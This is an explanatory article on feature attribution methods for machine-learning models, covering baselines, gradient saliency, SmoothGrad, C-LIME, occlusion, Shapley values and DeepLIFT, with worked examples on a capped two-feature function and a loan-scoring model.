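# Local and Global Perturbations and the Choice of Baseline in Feature Attribution

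## What a feature attribution compares

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a machine-learning model's predictions. Given a model and one input, an attribution method assigns each feature of the input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a number for how much it contributed to the output. A developer might use these numbers to see whether an image classifier identifies a cow from the animal itself or from the grass behind it. A bank might use them to tell an applicant which entries on a form counted against her.

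Dozens of such methods exist, and they often disagree. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both methods put the features in the same order. Sarpong and Commey (2026), who cite this comparison in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many of these disagreements to mathematical choices that users rarely see. Two methods may change the input in different ways and so measure different quantities, but both results are called importance.

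### The model, the input and the baseline

Let f be the model and x = (x1, …, xd) an input with d features. The output f(x) is a single number. If the model returns several, as an image classifier does with one score per class, f stands for the score of one class, usually the one the model predicts. The attribution is a vector φ = (φ1, …, φd), with one score per feature. For a photograph, the xi are pixel values, f(x) might be the score for "cat", and φ has the same shape as the photograph, so one can display it as a heatmap. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual colouring, with red for pixels that raise the score and blue for pixels that lower it. If x instead holds a loan applicant's income, debts and years in the current job, f(x) might be the score on which the bank bases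 its decision, and φ has three entries.

The gradient of f at x is also a vector with one entry per feature. Its entry ∂f/∂xi is the change in f per unit of change in xi, for a vanishingly small change in xi with all other features held fixed. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which a pixel's red value goes from 232 to 233, nothing else in the image changes, and the cat score falls from 96.5% to 96.4%. Dividing the change in the score by the change in the red value gives about −0.1 percentage points per step, which approximates the gradient's entry for that pixel.

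A feature's contribution is measured against a second input, called the baseline or reference, x'. Saying that income added 30 points to an applicant's score means that the score is 30 points higher than it would have been with some other income, such as no income at all, the average applicant's income, or that of a neighbour who got the loan. Each choice can give a different number, and none of them is wrong. Most methods that use a baseline divide the difference f(x) − f(x') among the features, so the choice of baseline answers Sarpong and Commey's question, "Compared to what?" Common choices they list are an input of all zeros, the population mean, a draw from the training data, and an input made for the type of data, such as a blurred copy of the image.

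Changing the baseline can change what an attribution explains. Mucsányi and colleagues show a photograph of a cat with one patch covered in grey, and the same photograph with a picture of a dog in that patch. The grey version tests how the patch contributes to the cat score, while the dog version addresses why the model predicts a cat rather than a dog. The baseline can also be chosen for text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that learned to fill in hidden words, and uses the symbol that marks a hidden word as the baseline, so each score measures the change from a hidden word to the actual one.

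People often use a baseline without consciously choosing it. Captum, a software library, sets the baseline to zero when the user supplies none, according to its *Integrated Gradients* documentation page. For the loan model, this means comparing the applicant with one who has no income, no debts and no time in a job. It is a separate question whether these zeros represent absent information.

### Small changes, replacements and paths

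A perturbation is a change made to an input to see what happens to the output. A local perturbation changes the input by a tiny amount, and its effect is measured by the gradient or an average of gradients at nearby points. It requires no baseline and has well-understood properties, but it covers only the immediate surroundings of x. A global perturbation replaces a feature's value. Ancona and colleagues use the simplest version, which sets one feature xi to zero at a time and subtracts the resulting output from f(x). This is closer to what people usually want to know, but someone must choose the replacement value, and the model must be run again for every feature.

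A hybrid perturbation is a series of small changes along a path from x' to x. The best-known hybrid method is integrated gradients (IG), which averages the gradients along the straight line between the two points and multiplies the average by x − x'. As *Null importance* (2026) points out, the result depends only on f, x and x', not on the data distribution. The relation between income and repayment among real borrowers affects an IG score only to the extent that training has built it into f. Mucsányi and colleagues place the methods on a spectrum from the single gradient to switching features off, with IG as the "middle ground".

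Ancona and colleagues sort them differently. They class a method as global if its scores express each feature's marginal effect on the output, whereas the textbook goes by how far the input moves. By their test, IG is global, and so is gradient × input, which multiplies each slope ∂f/∂xi by xi. Multiplying by the input (or by x − x') turns the slope into a marginal effect. The two tests give different results for gradient × input, because its scores have the form of contributions but rest on one infinitesimal change at x. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on baselines for image classifiers, accordingly classes it as local, while citing Ancona and colleagues for the distinction. Captum's documentation applies the multiplication test to different versions of IG. Users can switch off the factor x − x', and IG then counts as a "local" attribution, although the path from x' to x is the same.

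The textbook's division is more useful here because the subject is how methods change the input, so IG counts as hybrid from now on.

### Two meanings of "local"

The word "local" has another use, and it probably causes more confusion. A local explanation concerns one prediction, a global explanation the whole model. "Why did my loan get rejected?" is the example that Mucsányi and colleagues give of a request for a local explanation. It remains one whether the bank responds by nudging the income figure by a dollar or by setting it to zero. Scope and size of perturbation vary independently, and all four combinations are possible:

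| | Tiny change to a feature | Feature replaced outright |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One prediction | Slope of the score with respect to income, at one applicant's figures | Drop in one applicant's score after setting her income to zero |
| Whole model | Average size of that slope over all applicants | Average drop over all applicants after setting each income to zero |

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes work by Li and colleagues, who erased a word from each example in a dataset and averaged the effect on the model to get a global explanation. Erasing a word from a single sentence gives a local explanation.

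Some authors avoid the clash by choosing other words. Bastings and Filippova use "sensitivity" for how much a change in the input changes the output, and "saliency" for the marginal effect of each word on the prediction. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, keep "local" and "global" for scope and call the other pair "sensitivity" and "attribution". *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) calls methods that require a reference point "semi-local", because users can select different points for different purposes. None of these terms has become standard, so it helps to check whether "local" refers to scope, as in "local explanation", or to size, as in "local perturbation".

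### Slopes and contributions in a linear model

Ancona and colleagues explain why the size of the change matters with a model that predicts a saver's capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2

The slopes are 1.05 for x1 and 10 for x2. However much a saver has already invested, one more dollar returns almost ten times as much in x2 as in x1, so she should put it into x2. A saver with x1 = 100,000 and x2 = 1,000 has a predicted capital of 115,000. Compared with a baseline of zero for both, x1 contributed 1.05 × 100,000 = 105,000 and x2 contributed 10 × 1,000 = 10,000. (The paper misprints the second figure as 1,000, but its total of 115,000 requires 10,000.) Therefore, x1 contributed over ten times as much as x2, despite its smaller slope.

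Both rankings are correct, but one is for deciding where to spend the next dollar, and the other explains where the 115,000 came from. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) concludes that each kind of explanation should be compared only with others of its kind.

The ranking by contribution also depends on the baseline. Suppose the saver held 95,000 in x1 and nothing in x2 a year ago, and wants to know what her changes since then have added. With x' = (95,000, 0), the contribution of x1 shrinks to 1.05 × 5,000 = 5,250 and that of x2 stays at 10,000, so x2 now ranks first by contribution as well as by slope. Slopes, in turn, depend on units. If someone records x1 in thousands of dollars, its slope becomes 1,050 and exceeds that of x2, but its contribution doesn't change. Mucsányi and colleagues accordingly allow coefficients to be read directly as importance only when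 the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale.

It may seem odd, after this, that the literature describes local and global attributions as coinciding for linear models. Ancona and colleagues themselves write that the two "only converge when the model is linear", shortly after an example in which the rankings are opposite. The algebra shows what they can mean. Let

f(x) = w1·x1 + … + wd·xd + b

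If f is linear with weights w1, …, wd, its gradient is (w1, …, wd) at every point, and replacing xi with x'i lowers the output by wi·(xi − x'i), whatever values the other features have. Summed over all features, these contributions equal f(x) − f(x'). Each contribution is the same whether one measures it by taking a tiny step and scaling up the effect, replacing the feature in one go, or following a path, so the methods along the textbook's spectrum all agree. Ancona and colleagues also prove that the methods they class as global all return the same numbers on a linear model. These methods agree on the contribution, which is a different quantity from the slope. The two are equal only if xi − x'i = 1 or the slope is zero, and they can rank the features in opposite orders.

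The constant b drops out of the difference when x and the baseline x' lie on the same linear function, so the slopes are enough to account for the difference. They are not enough to recover the output itself, because a linear model with D features has D + 1 parameters, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) point out in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. Many neural networks, however, consist of a large number of linear pieces joined at kinks. If x lies on one piece and x' on another, the slopes at x are wrong for part of the path between them, and the constants need not cancel. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that, in general, no map of scores on a piecewise-linear function can both depend only on the piece around x and account for the output.

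Higgs and colleagues checked whether the difference shows up in an accurate network. They used the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that weather researchers use as a small model of chaos, and trained a network to predict its three state variables 0.25 time units ahead. The network fit held-out data almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999). Because they had the equations, they could calculate the slopes and contributions a correct model would have and compare each family of methods with its own reference. The families measured different things rather than approximating one true explanation, and they differed most clearly on the sign of a feature's influence. Few problems have only three inputs and known equations, and the size of the effect may not carry over to an image classifier. But the result shows that the methods can disagree even when the model is accurate.

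### A function with a ceiling

A single kink is enough to produce the difficulty. Take

f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2)

The function f adds two features and caps the sum at 1, as a bank might when scoring an applicant on two sources of income. The input is x = (2, 1), where the sum is 3 and the output is 1. The first baseline is x' = (0, 0), where the output is 0, so f(x) − f(x') = 1. The function rises with the sum at the baseline and is flat at the input. When f, x and x' are fixed, any difference between two methods' scores for x1 and x2 comes from how the methods change the input.

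## Local perturbations and what gradients measure

The simplest local method takes the gradient at the input as the explanation. For an image classifier, the result is called a saliency map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivate the method with a linear model, where the class score is w·x + b and the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network isn't linear, but near a given image x its first-order Taylor expansion is:

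f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∂f/∂x1·δ1 + … + ∂f/∂xd·δd

Here δ is a small change to the image. The right-hand side is a linear model in δ with the gradient's entries as its weights, so Simonyan and colleagues use the size of each entry as the importance of the corresponding pixel. If the network is piecewise linear, the expansion is exact as long as x + δ is on the same piece as x.

To draw the map, they drop the sign of each entry and keep the largest of the three entries for each colour pixel. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network, however many pixels there are. Dropping the sign loses information, but Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that it gave clearer pictures for photographs. They suggest that the sign depends on context, because a dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background has positive ones.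 The sign is useful for handwritten digits, which are always white in their data.

### What a gradient is good for

For questions about small changes, the gradient is the right tool. Its slopes are exact, though Mucsányi and colleagues stress that this is a different matter from listing the true causes of the prediction. It needs no baseline, so the model never has to process an artificial input. Adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered imperceptibly to make a classifier fail, are a good case. If an attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε, the Taylor expansion puts the largest possible change in the score at

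ε·(|∂f/∂x1| + … + |∂f/∂xd|)

An attacker moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of its slope. With 100,000 pixel values, slopes of 0.001 and ε = 0.01, the score moves by 1, although each pixel value contributes only 0.00001. Replacing one pixel at a time with black would be of little help here.

Saliency maps also contain some information about where an object is. Simonyan and colleagues entered them in a 2013 contest for locating objects in photographs, using a network trained only on class labels. They gave a colour-segmentation program the pixels with the top 5% of saliency values as examples of the object, and those with the lowest 30% as examples of the background. Their error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner and 50.0% for their own entry the year before, both of which had learned from marked object positions. The segmentation program contributed to this result, but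 it could not have located the objects from randomly chosen example pixels.

### Saturation

In the two-feature example, min(1, x1 + x2) is flat around the input (2, 1). The gradient there is (0, 0), so a saliency map gives neither feature any credit, although together they raise the output from 0 at the baseline to 1. The Taylor expansion around (2, 1) is the constant 1, which is correct nearby but wrong at the baseline (0, 0). The zero gradient correctly describes small changes, because the applicant's total income would have to fall by 2 before her score moved, but it does not explain where the score came from.

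*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) defines saturation as this flattening of the output around the input. The output doesn't have to stop changing completely. Sarpong and Commey use a smooth curve, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1. Multiplying the slope by the input doesn't change it, since the input is 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, includes an axiom, Sensitivity(a), that requires a nonzero score for a feature when the input and baseline differ only in that feature and have different outputs.

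Classifiers have a source of saturation built into their last step. They compute one unbounded score per class, called a logit, and convert the logits f1, …, fC into probabilities with the softmax function:

pi = e^(fi) / (e^(f1) + … + e^(fC))

With two classes, the gradient of the probability p1 is p1(1 − p1) times the gradient of f1 − f2, the difference between the logits. This factor is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.001 when p1 is 0.999, so the gradient of the probability shrinks as the model becomes more confident. One way to avoid this is to differentiate the logit instead. Simonyan and colleagues do so for a different reason, which they give when they generate images typical of a class. A class's probability can also rise because the scores of other classes fall, and they wanted to concentrate on the class in question.

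### Identical predictions, different gradients

A problem with logit gradients is that they can change while the model's probabilities stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function g(x) to every logit. This multiplies the softmax numerator and every term of the denominator by e^(g(x)), which cancels, so the probabilities are unchanged for every input. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g.

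Suppose a bank's classifier has min(1, x1 + x2) as the logit for "approve" and 0 as the logit for "reject". At (2, 1) the logits are 1 and 0, and the probability of approval is 0.731. If we add 5·x1 to both, the logits become 11 and 10, but the probability is still 0.731, and no applicant gets a different decision. The gradient of the "approve" logit, however, changes from (0, 0) to (5, 0), so the first income, x1, now looks decisive. Any function of the inputs can be added to both logits in this way, so one can choose it to make the saliency map show any picture.

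Such functions can arise in a real network without anyone planting them, because the usual training loss for classifiers depends on the logits only through the probabilities and so doesn't constrain a term that all logits share. This term doesn't affect the predictions, but a saliency map based on logit gradients mixes it with the terms that do. The gradient of the loss avoids the problem because the contributions of g cancel. But as Srinivas and Fleuret point out, this gradient is close to zero for very confident predictions, and random effects of training can then dominate it. Users therefore have to choose between the loss gradient, which saturates, and the logit gradient, which the predictions don't fully determine.

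Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that saliency maps highlight objects because each logit also acts as a rough model of what images of its class look like, with e^(fi(x)) proportional to how probable the image x is within class i. The logit's gradient then indicates which changes would make the image more typical of the class. To test this, they trained networks on small photographs in 100 classes, adding a training term that brought this implicit model closer to the real images in one version and a term that pushed it away in another. They then blanked out the pixels that each network's gradients ranked lowest and checked how well the network still classified the images. The first version did better than an ordinary network, and the second did worst.

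In a second, more telling experiment, Srinivas and Fleuret used the gradients of all these networks to rank pixels for the same ordinary network. Gradients from the first version identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. If another network's gradients explain a model better than its own, they probably reflect something about the images rather than about that model. This test also depends on a baseline, because blanked-out pixels need a replacement value, here the image's mean. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation, and they leave open why ordinary training produces a reasonable model of the images.

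### Noise and shattered gradients

Saliency maps are also noisy, with bright pixels scattered over parts of the image that look irrelevant. Smilkov and colleagues say that one can't tell in advance whether the network uses these pixels, but they attribute the noise to slopes that fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. They moved an image gradually towards a slightly noisy copy that a person could not distinguish from it. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the slopes for the red, green and blue values of one pixel changed considerably, even relative to the largest slope in the image.

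This is possible because a function's slope can change a great deal while its value barely changes. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of adding ε·sin(m·x) to a loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope changes by up to 10. Ordinary training rewards good outputs, and removing such ripples would barely improve them.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied how a network's depth affects its gradients. They built networks with one input, one output and 200 neurons in each hidden layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, so the gradient at one input gave practically no information about the gradient at the next.

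Each neuron is either active or switched off for a given input, and the gradient is a sum over all paths through active neurons. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half the neurons in each layer are active for any one input and a quarter are active for both of two inputs, so a neuron that is active for the first input has a one-half probability of being active for the second. Over L layers, the correlation between the two gradients falls to 1/2^L, which is below one in a thousand at ten layers. In residual networks, where connections skip over layers, the correlation falls much more slowly, to about 1/√L if the network also normalises and rescales its layers in a certain way.

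Sarpong and Commey list shattering as a failure of gradient explanations in deep networks generally, and call it stronger than saturation. The theory doesn't quite support that, because it describes untrained networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. Skip connections, which many current architectures have, also reduce it. The experiment by Smilkov and colleagues on a trained image classifier is better evidence that the slopes displayed in practice are unstable, although it follows a single pixel of a single image.

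### SmoothGrad

If nearby gradients vary at random around something meaningful, averaging them should help. This is the idea of SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues propose. One adds random noise from a normal distribution to every feature of x, computes the gradient at the noisy copy, repeats this n times and takes the average:

SG(x) = (1/n)·[∇f(x + ε1) + … + ∇f(x + εn)]

Each εk is a vector of independent noise values with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. There is still no baseline. The result estimates the gradient of a blurred version of f, whose value at each point is a weighted average of f around that point.

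In the two-feature example, the gradient at a noisy copy is (1, 1) if the sum of its features is below 1 and (0, 0) if the sum is above 1. This sum is normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation σ√2. With unlimited samples, each feature's SmoothGrad score is therefore the probability that the sum is below 1, which is Φ(−√2/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

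| Noise σ | Score of x1 and of x2 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.000001 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.240 |
| towards infinity | towards 0.5 |

At σ = 0.3, only about one noisy copy in 800,000 gets below the ceiling, so the scores are zero in practice and SmoothGrad has the same saturation problem as the plain gradient. At σ = 1 the scores are 0.079, and at σ = 2 they are three times that. Only the noise scale changes between rows. It determines how far from x the method samples gradients, and the user has to choose it, just as other methods require choosing a baseline. Even at σ = 1, the scores are average slopes rather than contributions. Both features get 0.079 although x1 is twice as large as x2, and the scores sum to about 0.16, far below the difference of 1 between the two outputs.

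Smilkov and colleagues recommend a noise level σ of 10% to 20% of the range between the smallest and largest input values. If incomes in the example ran from 0 to 3, σ would be between 0.3 and 0.6, and the scores would be below 0.01. They also saw little change in the pictures beyond 50 samples. At σ = 1, about four of 50 samples would fall below the ceiling, so the score of 0.079 would typically be off by 0.04 in either direction. An error of this size matters in a table with two columns but hardly matters in a picture, because the eye averages over neighbouring pixels.

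The evidence for these settings is visual. Smilkov and colleagues looked at a random sample of 200 images and judged the SmoothGrad maps more coherent than those of plain gradients and IG. They acknowledge that there is no ground truth to compare against and that the ideal noise level depends on the image. Mucsányi and colleagues warn of confirmation bias here, because a map can match what people expect to see without matching what the model uses.

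Researchers also disagree about what the averaging does. According to *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018), SmoothGrad approximately adds a series of higher derivatives, scaled by the noise, to the plain saliency map rather than smoothing the gradient. For smooth functions, the two accounts seem to describe the same average, because expanding the blurred gradient around x produces such a series. For functions with kinks, the series can fail to match the average. At (2, 1), every derivative of min(1, x1 + x2) is zero, so the series gives zero for any σ, but the actual average at σ = 1 is 0.079. The blurring account is therefore safer for the many image networks that have such kinks.

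### Fitting a line instead

A local explanation of this kind can be computed without gradients. LIME makes perturbed copies of the input, records the model's output for each and fits a simple model to the results. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari et al., 2021) studies C-LIME, a variant for continuous features. C-LIME draws the copies from a normal distribution centred on x, fits a linear function by least squares and reports its slopes as the scores. The paper proves that C-LIME and SmoothGrad return the same scores with unlimited samples.

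To prove this, let a be a noisy copy of x. The slopes that best fit f(a) are the covariances of f(a) with the features of a, divided by the noise variance σ². By Stein's lemma, a result about normal distributions, these slopes equal the average gradient. A bank that could query the two-feature model but not see its gradients would therefore also get 0.079 for each feature with σ = 1 by fitting slopes to its outputs.

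The equality holds only if both methods use the same normal distribution and C-LIME fits an ordinary linear function. Unlike standard LIME, C-LIME doesn't divide features into bins, give nearby copies more weight or penalise explanations that use many features. Adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights, for instance, would shrink the slopes, and the equality would no longer hold. So the theorem doesn't cover LIME as most people run it, least of all on images, where LIME greys out whole regions.

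In experiments with small networks on simulated, company bankruptcy and online shopping data, SmoothGrad and C-LIME nearly agreed after about 100 samples. These datasets had at most 15 features. An ordinary linear fit needs more samples than features, which is a serious obstacle for C-LIME on photographs, while SmoothGrad has no such minimum.

Agarwal and colleagues also bound how much the scores can differ between two nearby inputs. The bound grows with the largest gradient of f and is inversely proportional to σ. A larger σ therefore makes the explanation more stable between nearly identical applicants, but also less specific to x, because it averages over applicants who are less like her.

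### Who asks about a tiny change?

Few people want to know why a model made its prediction for x rather than for an infinitesimally different input. Mucsányi and colleagues call the question "oddly artificial" and see no reason why society would demand an answer. An applicant who asks why the bank turned her down is unlikely to be asking about one more cent of income. Some features, such as home ownership or the words in a text, are discrete and can't change slightly at all. Gradient methods for text therefore differentiate with respect to embeddings, the vectors that represent words or parts of words (tokens) inside the model, but a small step from the embedding of "good" generally leads to a point that represents no word.

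Gradients are nevertheless often applied to language models, where they show the same faults. *TracLLM* (2025) proposes a method for finding the passages in a long context that led to a model's answer, and compares it with a gradient method that adds up the sizes of the gradients over all tokens of a passage. The gradient method performed poorly, which the paper attributes to noise. *GrAInS* (2025) uses attributions to find the tokens that matter most when steering a model's behaviour. Of the gradient methods it tried, including plain gradients and SmoothGrad, IG was the most reliable for both language models and models that also take images. This would be expected if saturation were part of the problem, since a path to a baseline can reach beyond a wide plateau and a small amount of noise doesn't.

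The fault doesn't appear on every task. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares methods for ranking a language model's internal components rather than its inputs, using a score where higher is better. On four arithmetic tasks, input × gradient scored 0.14 each time, while IG scored between 0.91 and 1.20. On four tasks about matching verbs to their subjects, the two were almost level, at 1.10 to 1.26 for input × gradient and 1.10 to 1.27 for IG. These scores don't establish that saturation caused the failure in arithmetic, but they show that a local method's good results on one task are weak evidence of how well it will do on another, even within the same kind of model.

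## Global perturbations and the removal of features

Suppose an applicant asks the bank whether her score would have been the same without her second job. Mucsányi and colleagues call this "a much more natural question" than the one about infinitesimal changes. We can answer it directly with a global perturbation, which sets the income from that job to a reference value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* points out that when people blame something on a cause in everyday life, they also compare what happened with what would have happened without it.

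When there are several features, however, we can remove them one at a time, in groups, or in every possible combination, and the scores can differ even with the same reference value. To isolate the effect of this choice, the calculations below use zero as the reference value for every feature. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows, though, that zero can have an arbitrary meaning and then give counterintuitive scores.

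### Occlusion

The simplest global method is occlusion, which removes one feature or group of features at a time. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used it to test whether an image classifier recognises an object or only its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Image networks usually take inputs with the average training image subtracted, so grey pixels have values close to zero.

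One of their photographs shows a Pomeranian and a ball. The most probable label remained "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball visible. In a photograph of a car, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel, although the strongest feature map in the network's last convolutional layer responded to the text on the car.

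The method also works for other kinds of data. *Applicability Evaluation of Selected xAI Methods for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025) applies it to networks that process recorded pulses, replacing one stretch of the signal at a time with zeros. The networks' error rose sharply when the zeros covered the arrival of a pulse and hardly changed when they covered its decay.

If each group contains a single feature, the occlusion score of xi is

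f(x) − f(x with xi set to 0)

In the two-feature example, min(1, x1 + x2) at (2, 1), removing x1 leaves a sum of 1 and removing x2 leaves a sum of 2. The output stays at 1 in both cases, so the occlusion scores are (0, 0), the same as the gradient. But removing both features lowers the output from 1 to 0.

Even such a large change to the input leaves the function saturated. Ancona and colleagues show why by rewriting the occlusion score as xi multiplied by the average slope of f as xi alone moves from zero to its actual value. As x1 moves from 0 to 2, x2 stays at 1 and keeps the sum at or above the ceiling, so the slope is zero throughout.

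### Redundancy and double counting

Each zero correctly indicates that the applicant would have had the same score without that one income. But the two zeros together don't mean that her incomes didn't matter. A model that ignored both incomes would also give (0, 0), so occluding single features can't distinguish a redundant feature from an irrelevant one.

The opposite fault appears when a high output requires both features. The function f(x1, x2) = x1·x2 has an output of 1 at (1, 1). Removing either feature lowers the output to 0, so each gets an occlusion score of 1. The scores sum to 2, but the output is only 1 higher than at the baseline, so occlusion counts the same rise twice.

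For two features, the effect of removing both, minus the sum of their occlusion scores, is

f(without x1) + f(without x2) − f(x) − f(without both)

This is 1 + 1 − 1 − 0 = 1 for the capped sum and 0 + 0 − 1 − 0 = −1 for the product. It is zero if the model adds up a separate effect for each feature. Otherwise the scores add up to less or more than the total, and the effect of removing both features can't be determined from the scores alone.

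Ancona and colleagues found redundancy in a network that reads handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, but occlusion of single pixels did not. They then set pixels to the reference value one after another, starting with the highest scores under each method. The output changed faster at first with occlusion's ranking, but after about 20 pixels it had changed more with integrated gradients' ranking. They suggest that removing a single pixel from the middle matters little while the rest are there, but that removing several together matters more. Their test Sensitivity-n compares the effect of removing a group of features with the sum of those features' scores.

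### The size of the patch

Pixels in photographs are usually redundant because neighbouring pixels carry similar information. Removing one pixel from a dog's ear leaves the ear recognisable. Removing a larger patch can remove the whole ear, but it may also remove part of the background, and the patch's score does not show which of its pixels mattered. In the two-feature example, removing one feature at a time gives scores of (0, 0). Removing both gives the pair a score of 1 but does not determine how to divide that score between them.

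Ancona and colleagues occluded one photograph with grey squares of different sizes, and the maps focused on the main subject only when the squares were large. *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper on another heatmap method, tried masks from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 pixels for the class "tiger cat" and found 35 × 35 a good compromise between sharp results and a smooth appearance. This judgement about how the map looks doesn't establish that 35 × 35 matches the regions the network responds to, and a cat that fills more of the frame might need another size.

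### Shapley values

Instead of choosing one group size, one can try every combination. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a shared cost among the players who caused it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, define a version for models that they call Baseline Shapley. For a set S of features, let v(S) be the output when the features in S have their actual values and all others have their baseline values. One starts from the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one by one in some order, and records how much the output changes at each step. A feature's score is its average change over all possible orders:

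φi = sum over all sets S without i of |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)!/d! · (v(S with i) − v(S))

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

In the two-feature example, whichever feature is switched on first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives scores of (1/2, 1/2). For the product at (1, 1), the first feature adds nothing and the second adds 1, so the scores are again (1/2, 1/2). Averaging over orders corrects both faults because the changes along any single order sum to f(x) − f(x'), and therefore the averaged scores do too. This property is called completeness.

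Averaging gives the two functions the same scores, even though either feature is enough by itself in the first case and both are needed in the second. An applicant with scores of (1/2, 1/2) therefore can't tell whether losing one income would reduce the output to zero or leave it unchanged. She could tell from occlusion, which is better for predicting the effect of a single removal, although Shapley values are better for dividing credit.

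The term "Shapley values" covers more than one method. One version replaces absent features with baseline values, while others draw replacements from a distribution, sometimes conditional on the remaining features, as *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) describes.

The number of model runs required is a serious obstacle. Occlusion needs one run per feature, so removing each pixel of a 224 × 224 photograph separately takes 50,176 runs. Exact Shapley values need an output for every combination of features, so 20 features require about a million runs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* notes that even a single order takes 10,000 runs for an image of 100 × 100 pixels. To reduce the number of runs, people sample the combinations and group pixels into larger regions. Mucsányi and colleagues warn that sampling adds considerable variance, which makes the scores less trustworthy,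 and grouping again requires a choice of patch size.

### Gradient × input as a one-step estimate

Gradient × input estimates the effect of setting each feature to zero by multiplying the feature's slope by its value. This takes much less computation, since one backward pass gives the scores of all features, but it assumes that the slope at x stays constant as the feature goes to zero. The user doesn't have to supply a baseline, but Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that the method implicitly uses a reference of all zeros.

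The estimate equals the occlusion score whenever f is linear in xi between zero and its actual value. That holds for both functions here, so gradient × input also gives (0, 0) for the capped sum and (1, 1) for the product, with the same redundancy and double counting. If the slope changes between those two points, the scores can differ greatly. Shrikumar and colleagues use the example of a single ReLU (a unit that returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise) that computes max(0, x − 10). At x = 10.01 the output is 0.01 and the slope is 1, so gradient × input gives x a score of 10.01, about a thousand times the effect of setting x to zero. At x = 9.99 the output and the score are both 0, so increasing x by 0.02 raises the score by 10.01 but the output by only 0.01.

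How often this matters depends on the network. Ancona and colleagues found that, on one network for handwritten digits with smooth units in place of ReLUs, gradient × input approximated occlusion better than the other gradient-based methods did. They take this as a sign that the slope at x was close to the average slope for each feature. This may not hold for a deeper network, but it is easy to check by occluding a sample of features and comparing the results with the estimates.

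### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues propose, keeps the single backward pass but replaces the slope at each unit with a ratio of finite changes. First, one runs the model on the baseline and on x and stores the value of every unit. Under the method's Rescale rule, a unit with one input then gets the multiplier

(output at x − output at baseline) / (input at x − input at baseline)

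Linear steps keep their ordinary weights. The method multiplies these numbers along each path from a feature to the output, adds the products, and multiplies the sum by xi − x'i.

A small network can compute the two-feature example as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). Between the baseline and the input (2, 1), the number inside the ReLU goes from 1 to −2, and the ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0. The ReLU's slope at −2 is zero, so the gradient vanishes, but its multiplier is the ratio of the two changes, (−1)/(−3) = 1/3. The minus signs before the ReLU and before each feature cancel, so each feature's total multiplier is also 1/3. Multiplying by the changes in the features, 2 and 1, gives scores of (2/3, 1/3).

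These scores are complete, like the Shapley values, but they divide the credit in proportion to income. Raising the first income from 2 to 20 widens the difference between the methods. The Shapley values remain (1/2, 1/2) because either income alone still reaches the ceiling, whereas DeepLIFT gives x1 about 0.95 and x2 about 0.05. The model doesn't determine whether income far above the ceiling should earn extra credit.

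The Rescale rule can miss the contribution of a feature that is useful only together with another. Take min(x1, x2) at (2, 1), computed as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). Removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the rule gives (0, 1), which assigns all the credit to the smaller feature. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore propose a second rule, RevealCancel, which separates the positive and negative contributions to each unit and averages their effects over both orders of adding them, like a small Shapley calculation inside the unit. In this example, RevealCancel gives (1/2, 1/2).

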